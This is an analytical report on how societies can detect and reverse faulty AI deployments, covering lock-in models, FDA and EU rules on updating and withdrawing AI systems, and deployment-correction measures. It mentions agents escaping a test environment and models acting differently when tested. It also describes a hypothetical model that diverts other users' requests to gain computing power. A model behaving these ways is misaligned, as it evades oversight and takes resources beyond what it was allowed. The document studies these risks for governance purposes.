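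So the two models differ mainly in where knowledge comes from. Reversibility also matters. Gans finds that people who expect AI to be beneficial should still slow down if they can't undo adoption, whichever way they learn. But only learning through use gives anyone a reason to deploy a system they expect, on average, to do harm.

Fisher and Hanemann had drawn the same distinction in 1985. They thought that knowledge about environmental damage usually comes from separate research, whereas an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. They also asked how much development is needed to learn something. A few exploratory wells may reveal nearly as much as a whole oilfield. If AI is similar, a small trial could provide most of the knowledge, and the argument for rapid adoption would support trials instead.

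The record of AI faults partly supports each view. Testers had sensed a problem with GPT-4o before the April 2025 update, but OpenAI learned only from mass use how much people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice. Gans gives a plausible reason for this difference: a laboratory can measure a system's direct effects but has trouble predicting how people will change their behaviour in response. A developer can look for dangerous hacking abilities before release, and has good reason to, but emotional dependence is much harder to study without users.

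Neither model includes entrenchment that grows over time. In Acemoglu and Lensman's economy, a sector that adopted the technology last week is as likely to be stuck with it as one that adopted it 30 years ago. Gans considers only adoption that is fully reversible or fully irreversible. In both models, society also withdraws the technology wherever it can once it knows about the harm, but the officials behind Robodebt did not do this.

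In both models, the absence of bad news is also evidence that a system works, but its strength depends on how likely overseers are to notice a fault. Suppose a system has a 20 per cent chance of having a fault. A year without bad news reduces that chance to 2.4 per cent if overseers had a 90 per cent chance of noticing the fault, but only to 18.4 per cent if they had a 10 per cent chance. Years of convictions were weak evidence that Horizon worked because its overseers were unlikely to notice its faults.

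### When users learn their beliefs from the system

A lack of complaints is even less informative if an AI system shapes the opinions of the people who might complain about it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could happen through a feedback loop. Language models learn what people believe from their writing and ratings, repeat those beliefs to users, and then learn from the same users again. They hypothesize that a population could eventually settle on false beliefs this way and become very hard to persuade otherwise.

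Their mathematical model has a group of users and one AI system, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user gathers private evidence and then consults the AI, which bases its estimate on all the users' beliefs. The users mistake its answer for independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. They then report their more confident beliefs to the AI, and the process repeats.

Let $n$ be the number of users, $a$ the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and $h$ the weight each user gives to the AI's answer. The loop amplifies itself when

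$$n \times a \times h > 1.$$

With 100 users, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. If both weights are 0.2, the product of the weights and the number of users is 4, so confidence from old opinions grows roughly fourfold each time it passes through the AI and back. New evidence arrives at a steady rate, so it soon has little effect. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group becomes certain of a wrong answer above the threshold and eventually finds the truth below it.

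The proof does not establish how far from the truth the group will settle, and even a very small error counts as wrong. The condition is also harder to meet in a large population than it looks, because people usually give each member of a crowd less weight than they give a friend. Fact-checking could weaken the loop further, as could AI abilities that don't come from imitating people.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy played a person with an opinion on a disputed subject, such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy played an expert, who summarised everyone's opinions and reported the summary to them. On all four subjects, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence. All the participants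 were also the same model, which probably made agreement easier than it would be among people.

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, kept those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. They then checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a new version of a model. Gradual influences, such as users' growing experience, should not produce a sudden change on exactly those dates.

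On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three switches the researchers could study. The longer trends were less consistent, as variety in these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

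This is early evidence of an effect, and Qiu and colleagues say they don't know what caused the drops in variety. People may have used the new versions for different tasks. Less varied messages also do not prove that anyone's beliefs changed, that the beliefs were false, or that users would have resisted correction. The researchers call for randomised experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run.

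Developers use people's judgements to find faults and, as with GPT-4o, to train new versions. If the hypothesis is right, users who have learned a mistaken belief from a model will give high ratings to answers that repeat it, and the next version will learn it too. Waiting would then reduce the chance of detection as well as raise the cost of repair. In the benefits agency's case, a fall in $d$ from 0.5 to 0.3 would be enough to make reversibility not worth its cost.

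### Could AI make an institution permanent?

Mistaken beliefs that spread by accident can also fade when someone offers a better explanation. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) consider whether a powerful institution could deliberately prevent such changes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that with AGI, an institution could keep pursuing the same goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

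Their argument starts with exact copying. Human institutions pass on their aims through writing and teaching, and each generation interprets them a little differently, but computers can detect and correct copying errors. Suppose an institution stores three copies of each piece of data and uses the majority version. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. Five copies reduce this to about 0.001 per cent. The institution could also store an entire AI system that understands its goals, and restart it to ask how they apply to a new situation.

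This part of the argument is strong when applied to data. Applying old goals to a new world is harder, because the stored system must first learn what has changed, and how someone explains the situation may influence its answer. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving many copies different explanations and letting them debate. The debate would expose some disagreements, but the copies would still share any misunderstanding they started with.

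The institution could duplicate its data, AI systems and equipment across many sites, so that no single accident, such as a fire or earthquake, would destroy it. This works only if the sites fail independently. Sites running identical software share the same weaknesses, so one attack could affect them all at once. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this and name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control such an institution would need.

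The institution would also need enforcers that stayed loyal. Governments have fallen because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technologies changed people's values, or soldiers refused to obey. A world government run by AI might avoid all of these threats. It would have no foreign rivals, its AI systems would not age, and it would not need human soldiers. It could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier state, have them supervise one another, and test them in simulated crises. If an argument kept changing their minds, the government could stop them from hearing it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

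Loyalty is the weakest part of the case at present. OpenAI could not keep its agents inside a test environment in July 2026, and some models already behave differently when they detect a test. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain of this part than of the others, but they think people could probably solve the problem with enough time and money, since a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods without worrying about competitors. They add that a failure to control AGI would probably leave uncontrolled AI systems in charge rather than bring back today's more changeable politics.

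The main objection to forecasting permanence is that tiny risks add up over long periods. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its risk of failing in any year below about 1 in 1.4 million. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a collapse without recovery. An institution that faced only this risk would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. They reply that an AI civilisation would be much tougher than ours, since it wouldn't need crops or sunlight.

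Nobody could verify such a low failure rate from experience. Even 1,000 years without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that an institution's annual risk of failing was below about 0.3 per cent. Confidence in its permanence would have to come from an engineering argument that identified every important way the institution could fail, and Finnveden and colleagues admit they can't rule out every source of drift.

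They also offer a more general reason to expect permanence. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. That is true, but society will stay there only if the chance of leaving is practically zero, and nobody can measure that chance.

However, an institution could do serious damage without lasting a million years. If it blocked correction for a century, it would do so for the whole lives of nearly everyone born under it. Finnveden and colleagues note that permanence could also develop gradually. A government might first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to become secure for centuries. Each step could seem like a reasonable precaution against war or disorder, particularly if AI was making the world change unusually fast. This possibility is a better reason to protect reversibility early than any forecast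 about the distant future.

### Can stability protect the right to change course?

Stable arrangements can also keep choices open. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could resist all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. It might permanently protect basic rights or stop any group from imposing its values on everyone else. A society without such protection could lose its freedom to disagree the first time a determined faction won power. On this view, pluralism needs some rules that are very hard to change, much as the sub-postmasters needed courts that the Post Office could not abolish.

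This is a good argument for stable rules about how people make changes, but not for permanent answers to the questions those rules let people decide. In practice, the rules and the answers are hard to separate, because someone has to decide who may vote, which proposals are allowed, and what counts as honest reflection. If the AI systems that enforce the rules get any of these wrong, people may have no permitted way to correct the mistake, because it affects the procedure they would have to use.

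The same enforcement would also remove a protection that human institutions have always had. Rulers have needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, who could refuse to cooperate if a government cancelled an election or ignored a court. Loyal AI systems could do all of these workers' jobs. Finnveden and colleagues correctly say that an institution could make revolution impossible and still let people change it by voting. But if it stopped counting the votes honestly, nobody outside it could force it to start again.

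## How can rules let AI systems change without losing oversight?

A regulator approves an AI system as it exists at the time, but the maker will soon want to change it. If every change needs a new approval, repairs have to wait. The FDA took a median of 162 days to authorise the 168 AI medical devices it approved in 2024 (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*). A maker that retrained its software every three months would have a second version ready before the FDA had decided on the first.

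If developers can change an approved system without new approval, the original approval soon describes a version that nobody uses any more. For example, users could have learned very little about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o from a certificate issued for the first version about a year earlier. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) attributes this problem to approval processes that regulators designed for products that don't change.

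### Approving changes in advance

The FDA uses predetermined change control plans. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the main US law on food, drugs and medical devices. A maker normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C removes that requirement if the change follows a plan that the FDA authorised along with the device.

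FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists each change the maker intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and what results the new version must achieve before release. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. A plan can even cover changes that the software makes automatically as it learns from new data. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the guidance, FDA officials advised makers to list only a few specific changes that they could properly test.

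A maker still needs a new review to change the device's purpose or, in most cases, the plan itself. It usually needs one too if it makes a planned change in an unplanned way. In one example from the guidance, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains the model as planned, but has to test it against a different reference standard (the source of the correct answers) from the one in the protocol. The FDA would require a new submission.

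Small losses could add up over many updates. Suppose a tool detects 90 per cent of cases, and its plan lets each update be up to 2 percentage points worse than the version before. After ten updates, the tool could detect only 70 per cent without breaking the plan. The FDA asks makers to compare each modified version with the unmodified device, which would stop the decline at 88 per cent. A competitor that seeks clearance by showing its product is equivalent to this tool must also compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version later changed under the plan.

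### One X-ray tool, two changes

Another hypothetical example in the guidance is a tool that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model to catch more misplaced tubes and to make it work with more types of X-ray machine.

Suppose the tool catches 85 per cent of misplaced tubes and the plan sets a target of 92 per cent. The maker retrains the tool on new images, runs the tests in the protocol, and reaches the target. It also confirms that the tool works equally well on the additional machines. The maker can then update the labelling and release the new version without asking the FDA again, but must keep a record of the change.

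The maker then uses the same images to teach the tool to spot a collapsed lung. This change needs a new submission because it isn't in the plan. That seems right even though the tool spots collapsed lungs as accurately as misplaced tubes. The FDA has considered what happens when the tool overlooks a misplaced tube, but never what happens when a radiologist relies on it to find collapsed lungs.

The arrangement helps less with unexpected faults. If hospitals found that the tool performed badly on children, the maker's plan might not cover the repair. The maker could warn hospitals at once, but it might have to wait months for permission to release a better model. A plan can reduce this problem by allowing retraining for any group of patients for whom the tool performs below a set level. Even so, faults the maker hasn't thought of are much harder to plan for than improvements.

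### What makers have done with their plans

Few makers use these plans. Almarie and colleagues found them in only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent. Low uptake that year is unsurprising, because the FDA did not finish its guidance until December. But Patryk Dabek and colleagues later looked at 2023 to 2025 and also found that most makers of AI devices had no plan. They called this a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*.

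Plans are optional, and a maker that wants one for a device already on sale has to make a new submission. Makers of older devices therefore face the delay that a plan would later save them. Even so, 44.9 per cent of the radiology AI devices in a 2026 analysis cited in *From model failure to system harm* had received software updates. Some of those updates were presumably too minor to need a new authorisation.

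Fibresolve shows what a change under a plan can look like. It analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version if that information is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

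The new version identified 37 of those 83 patients, compared with 34 for the old one. It was right about 191 of the 217 patients without the disease, compared with 188. The two versions disagreed about only 10 patients, and these totals imply that the new one was right about eight of them. That is not enough evidence to show that it is better, but the plan did not require an improvement, and the new version passed both of the plan's tests. The first was to meet the same minimum standards as the original, by identifying more than 30 per cent of patients with the disease and being right about more than 80 per cent of those without it. The second was to have good evidence that it was less than 10 percentage points worse than the old version on either measure.

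This is mildly encouraging, because the maker added a new kind of model without a new authorisation and the device did not get worse on the test. But some of the study's authors work for the maker, and the patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test can't show how either version performs on patients today. Both versions also missed more than half of the patients with the disease, and a plan that maintains a device's existing performance leaves weaknesses like this in place.

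### Weaker checks after approval

The most serious criticism of the FDA's approach is that it relies on monitoring devices after they go on the market, when the agency's oversight is weakest. Rost points out that finding problems then depends largely on the maker's own reports. The FDA's guidance recommends, but doesn't require, that makers explain how they will detect falling performance and whether they can restore an earlier version. However, section 515C lets the agency require a maker to notify it when a device doesn't work as intended under its plan.

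The available figures can't show whether this monitoring works. Makers had recalled 43 (4.8 per cent) of the 903 AI devices in a study cited by *From model failure to system harm*. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* puts the recall rate at 5.8 per cent for devices cleared up to July 2023, and notes that this is lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices may be safer, but hospitals may also find a wrong answer from software harder to notice than a broken pump, and so report fewer faults.

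Independent researchers often can't fill this gap. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* cites a finding that makers had published clinical performance studies for only about half of AI devices. There are also many more devices to watch. The FDA had issued 1,614 authorisations by June 2026, about 60 per cent of them in 2023 or later, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

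Developers are also beginning to use language models to grade the answers of other medical AI systems and to choose which updates to keep. If the grader rewards the wrong thing, each update can score higher while patients get worse advice. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each update chosen this way, which would restore a human check but lose some of the speed that made automatic grading attractive. It notes that the FDA, in a 2026 discussion paper, asks how to evaluate such an automated supervisor but doesn't specify what evidence a maker needs for an update the supervisor has chosen.

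### How the EU AI Act treats change

The EU regulates changes to AI systems through a general law, the AI Act, whereas the United States leaves them to the agency for each sector, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains. The Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to high-risk ones, which include AI for hiring, lending and policing, and AI in some products that have their own safety laws. The provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before putting a high-risk system on the market.

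Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. For the X-ray tool, these rules would probably lead to the same two results as the FDA's.

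The main difference is who approves the plan. Rost notes that the Act leaves most assessments to the provider and requires an outside body only for biometric identification. (AI in medical devices and similar products also goes through those products' own approval systems.) A company that sells hiring software can therefore write its own plan, judge it adequate, and later decide whether a change falls within it. National authorities can check afterwards, but by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had designated both authorities the Act requires.

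The Act also makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system responsible as its provider, so an employer that knows how to fix a fault in its hiring software may still prefer to wait for the supplier.

Article 112 requires the Commission to review the Act itself. Every year it must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and it must report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. Most amendments still need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. But the Commission can add new uses to the existing high-risk areas on its own unless one of them objects. A veto player therefore has to act to stop such a correction, which makes it easier to pass than if both institutions had to approve it.

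### Does the Act reward leaving old systems alone?

Article 111 exempts high-risk systems from the Act if they are already on the market when the new duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but a private employer's hiring software or a bank's credit scoring has no such deadline.

Suppose an old hiring program unfairly marks down people who have taken career breaks. A redesign would cost its maker 50, bring in 120 from customers who would otherwise leave, and spare applicants losses of 400. Complying with the Act would cost the maker another 200. If the Act covered old systems anyway, the maker would have to pay the 200 with or without the redesign, so redesigning would leave it 70 better off. Under Article 111, the maker has to pay the 200 only if it redesigns the program, so it would lose 130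 by fixing the fault and would do better to leave it alone.

Small repairs are less of a problem. According to the Act's preamble, "significant change" means much the same as substantial modification, so fixing a crash or closing a security hole shouldn't bring an old system under the Act. Removing a bias is harder to classify. It could well affect compliance, and because the old system never had a first assessment, its maker can't point to a list of changes planned in advance. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to remove the bias.

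American air pollution law offers evidence that this sort of rule can discourage changes. Since the 1970s, it has required new industrial plants to meet strict standards while exempting old ones until their owners make major modifications. John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone found in 2004 that the rule discouraged owners in New York State from modifying their plants. James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that power companies invested less in the coal plants most exposed to the rule after the government began enforcing it more strictly, though they found no clear effect on emissions. Software is much cheaper to replace than a power station, so the effect may be smaller for AI.

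Providers also have reasons to update old systems. Customers may insist on a system that complies with the Act, and laws against discrimination still apply to old software. But the simplest remedy is a deadline for every old system to comply, whether or not it has changed. The Act already sets one for general-purpose models released before August 2025. Their providers have until August 2027 to comply, so they gain nothing by leaving the models unaltered.

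### The change of dates in July 2026

The EU enlarged the group of exempt systems when it postponed the high-risk duties. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due to start. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law moved the duties for listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Companies therefore have 16 more months to put hiring software on the market under the old terms.

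Supporters of the delay had a good practical argument. The technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready, and many countries had not set up their authorities. A company could have spent heavily on tests that turned out to be the wrong ones. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

The Commission's response that month did lasting damage to its credibility. Its spokesman said there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. Four months later the Commission proposed a delay, which left companies that had believed the spokesman worse off than those that had ignored him. More than 100 civil society groups attacked the wider package of digital reforms as a historic rollback of people's rights.

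Rost asks whether the deferral means that the EU's system can correct itself. The system did correct an unrealistic timetable, and the same amending law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so not every change relaxed the rules. But the delay will lead to better rules only if the standards are ready by December 2027. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which give companies more certainty but leave the EU with the same problem if the standards are late again.

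### Sunset clauses, reviews and planned adaptation

Lawmakers have several ways to make sure that someone reconsiders a rule, and these differ mainly in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Arrangement | What the law requires | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A decision to renew the rule by a set date | The rule ends |
| Scheduled review | A report on how well the rule works | The rule stays |
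| Planned adaptation | New evidence, gathered for a fresh look at the rule | The rule usually stays |

A sunset clause forces people who want to keep a rule to act before it expires, which can be useful or dangerous depending on the rule. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it. In 2019 Idaho's legislature adjourned without renewing the state's regulations, all of which were due to expire. The governor reissued most of them as temporary rules but cut or simplified a large share. The deadline made officials review rules they might otherwise have left alone for decades, though it gave them very little time to judge which ones people needed.

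For AI, it makes more sense to put an expiry date on permission to use a system than on the rules that protect people from it. The system then has to stop unless someone renews the permission. The AI Act does this in the few cases where an outside body certifies a high-risk system, since certificates last no more than four or five years. A similar limit on Robodebt would have made officials ask for permission to continue, and someone might then have asked to see the legal advice. The limit would have been less useful if the same officials had also granted the permission.

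Scheduled reviews often change little. A 1980 US law requires agencies to review rules within ten years if those rules significantly affect small businesses. The Department of Health and Human Services admitted that it had often failed to do this, and in January 2021 it adopted a rule that would make its regulations expire if it did not review them in time. The next administration withdrew that rule before it took effect. The European Court of Auditors found in 2018 that the EU had a well-established system for reviewing its laws, but that review clauses were often unclear about what they required.

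Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen (2010) used the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that commit in advance to reconsider a rule from scratch and also make a systematic effort to produce the evidence for doing so. A review date alone therefore doesn't qualify. They surveyed US regulation of health, safety and the environment and found only a few programmes that did both. The survey was a first search for examples, so it can't establish how much better these programmes perform than others.

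One of their examples was the limit on fine particles in the air. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review such limits every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee, and the government pays for research on the health effects. The annual limit was 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, and the EPA reduced it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. Reviews in 2006 and 2020 left it unchanged. The agency often missed its deadlines, and health and environmental groups repeatedly had to sue to make it finish its reviews. Scheduled reviews can change rules, but this one had government-funded research and a deadline that outsiders could enforce in court. Article 112 of the AI Act sets deadlines for the Commission but provides no comparable standing research programme on the harms of deployed AI.

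### Can a fixed procedure prevent lobbying and uncertainty?

Adjustable rules give companies a reason to spend money on changing the rules, and less reason to spend it on complying. Companies can also adapt their products to the way a rule is written. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies may split up or relabel systems to stay out of a high-risk category without making them any safer. Regulators can update the categories, but companies will then adapt again.

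A common reply is to keep the procedure for change fixed and let only the content vary. Everyone then knows when a rule may change, who will decide and what evidence they will consider. This can make compliance more worthwhile even if rules change just as often. Take a company that saves 1 in each year that a rule remains in force. If the rule has a 20 per cent chance of ending each year, the expected saving is 5. Now suppose that regulators can end it only at a review every five years. To keep the long-run rate of change the same, the rule must have a 33 per cent chance of surviving each review. The expected saving is then

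$$\frac{5}{1 - 0.8^5} \approx 7.4.$$

A company whose compliance system costs 6 would build it under the five-year schedule but not under the yearly one. But a bad rule could last up to five years, so the procedure also needs an emergency route, such as the FAA's power to issue a directive first and take comments afterwards.

A fixed procedure also shifts some of the lobbying to the choice of who runs it. In 2018 the EPA disbanded the panel of outside experts advising it on fine particles. It kept the existing limit in 2020, then tightened it in 2024 under a new president, following the same statutory procedure both times. In November 2025, under another administration, the EPA asked a court to strike down the 2024 limit, which would have been quicker than a new review.

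Legislatures can also change the procedure. The EU set the AI Act's dates by law and later delayed them by law, as it was entitled to. No parliament can fully bind its successors, nor should it. But a procedure is more credible if changing it is slower and more public than using it. By that test, the EU's delay was at least better than quietly declining to enforce the Act.

A change control plan can also allow a faulty update if the tests in its protocol miss the fault, and the maker usually chooses those tests. Suppose OpenAI had needed such a plan for GPT-4o, and the plan had allowed any update that did well on the company's fixed test questions and that users liked in an A/B test. The sycophantic update of April 2025 would have complied. The testers who thought the model "felt" slightly off would have had no failed test to point to, and OpenAI could have released the update with a regulator's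 approval.

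## What makes it possible to withdraw or replace a system in use?

People can still withdraw a faulty update that has passed every test a regulator agreed to, if someone has the power to withdraw it and its users can manage without it. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, treats these as separate conditions. The first, "authoritative corrigibility", means that a well-supported complaint can reach somebody who must answer it with reasons and who can change how an institution uses the system. The second, "retained option value", means that a workable alternative still exists after the institution has committed itself, such as another supplier, an older method, or a way to drop the AI and keep the service running.

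Tran illustrates the difference with two imaginary hospitals. In the first, an oversight committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe fallback, so more legal power would not help. The second hospital could easily switch to another system, but another supplier would not help because nobody there has to consider a complaint.

The two conditions also affect each other. Suppose the committee thinks there is a probability $p$ that a system has a fault that will do harm $H$ if it stays on, and that suspending it will cost patients $C$. The committee should suspend it when

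$$pH > C.$$

If $H$ is 100 and $C$ is 40, the committee should wait until it is more than 40 per cent sure of the fault. If a good fallback reduces $C$ to 5, the committee need only be more than 5 per cent sure. A hospital with a fallback can therefore act on the first few worrying reports, and acting does less damage if the reports turn out to be wrong.

There is little evidence of how often either condition holds. The OECD, IMF and World Bank statistics that Tran examined cover resources such as research spending and broadband, but barely measure either condition.

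### Who can order a withdrawal?

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Withdrawal aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall aims to get it back from organisations that already have it, take it out of service or disable it. A provider that runs the system on its own computers can do both by switching it off. But if hundreds of clinics have installed it, withdrawal alone stops new sales and leaves every existing copy running.

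The Act gives the first duty to the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the organisations using it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. But the EU has postponed these and other duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*.

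National authorities can act if the company does not. The European Commission's *Article 79* requires an authority to evaluate a system if it has good reason to think the system is dangerous. If the system breaks the Act, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company does too little, the authority can ban or withdraw the system in its own country, and must notify the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months. This procedure depends on finding a breach, so until the high-risk duties begin, an authority would usually have no rule to enforce against a biased hiring program.

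The Commission itself oversees general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that refuses. Before making a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue", in which a provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

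Under Article 93, the Commission may request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It may request withdrawal without such a finding, provided that withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate". A company could reasonably argue that withdrawal, as the stronger remedy, should require at least as much evidence.

On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised recalls in connection with specific incidents before. Its known actions were milder. In late August it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, mainly ones it was not already in informal contact with, and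 it had received an incident report from OpenAI. In October it was still reviewing the companies' replies and had not named them, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). There was no public sign by then that it had asked for a model to be withdrawn.

The Commission has been preparing to use its powers. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that it added 38 people to the office that supervises AI companies and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. But many European businesses have built products on American models, which puts the Commission in a similar position to the committee at Tran's first hospital. Cornelißen advises project managers to treat losing a model in the EU as a separate risk, with a low probability and, for products that rely on AI agents, a high impact. If few project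 managers do so, the Commission will have a good reason to hesitate.

American states have concentrated on reporting. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. A company that fails to report may be fined, but neither law lets an official order a model withdrawn. California's law doesn't require an outside audit either. An official who receives an alarming report can press the company to act, or the state can sue under another law. Tran similarly argues that advisory panels may raise awareness but can't correct anything if their findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment.

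### Measures short of shutdown

Withdrawing a system also hurts people who were using it harmlessly, so overseers need milder options. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out five types of measure that developers can combine, drawing on how security teams respond to computer break-ins.

| What the developer limits | Example | Where it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some accounts, or keep only approved customers | A known group is misusing the model |
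| Frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Someone is mass-producing misinformation |
| Functions | Filter answers, or stop customers retraining the model | The model can produce dangerous biological designs |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off web access | The model is too unreliable for a particular job |
| Availability | Remove the model from the market, or destroy it | The model is dangerous and nobody knows why |

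One of their imaginary incidents shows how a developer might move from one measure to another. A model with internet access starts diverting other customers' requests to gain computing power for a task of its own. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15 per cent of its answers have nothing to do with the question, rising to 30 per cent over the next hour. When unsatisfactory answers reach 3 per cent, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team concludes that there has been a hack. The chief executive is asleep, but the response plan lets the team's leader shut the model down without asking. The company later finds that the model was responsible, and refuses to bring back an earlier version until it knows whether that one would do the same.

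In this story, people see only about a tenth of the bad answers, because other software receives the rest. Even if they report every one they see, complaints will reach the automatic rule's limit of 3 per cent of all answers only when 30 per cent are bad. A rule that relies on complaints will therefore be slow for any model that mostly serves other software. The company could set a lower limit, but it would then get more false alarms, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who get too many start to ignore them.

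Withdrawing a system also depends on someone having decided in advance who can act. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic measures where a person would be too slow, for instance to stop a model sending someone the design of a new pathogen. For less predictable cases, they point to the Andon cord at Toyota, which any worker on the production line could use to stop it. Amazon adopted the idea for customer service, where staff can withdraw a product from sale after reports of defects. Giving more people this power makes both needed and mistaken stops more likely. O'Brien and colleagues don't recommend a particular division of authority.

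Later work has extended the framework more than it has tested it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) fits the measures into a wider security plan and adds that they need continuous monitoring and thresholds for when to use them. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for documented procedures for slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a version with notice and ending the service. Four suppliers offered some of these procedures. Developers could therefore build much of the framework from ordinary commercial tools.

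Companies have been vaguer about when they would use the strongest measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one company's plan that named full removal from the market as a last resort but did not specify what would trigger it. In 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still called for standard instructions on when to revoke access or restore an earlier version, and for exercises to test those instructions before companies adopted them widely. Nearly three years after O'Brien and colleagues proposed the framework, it was apparently still unclear how well such procedures would work under pressure.

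### What has to be ready beforehand

Italy provides some evidence of how a sudden withdrawal disrupts work. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose, which may explain some of the recovery. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few organisations can have depended on it for anything essential.

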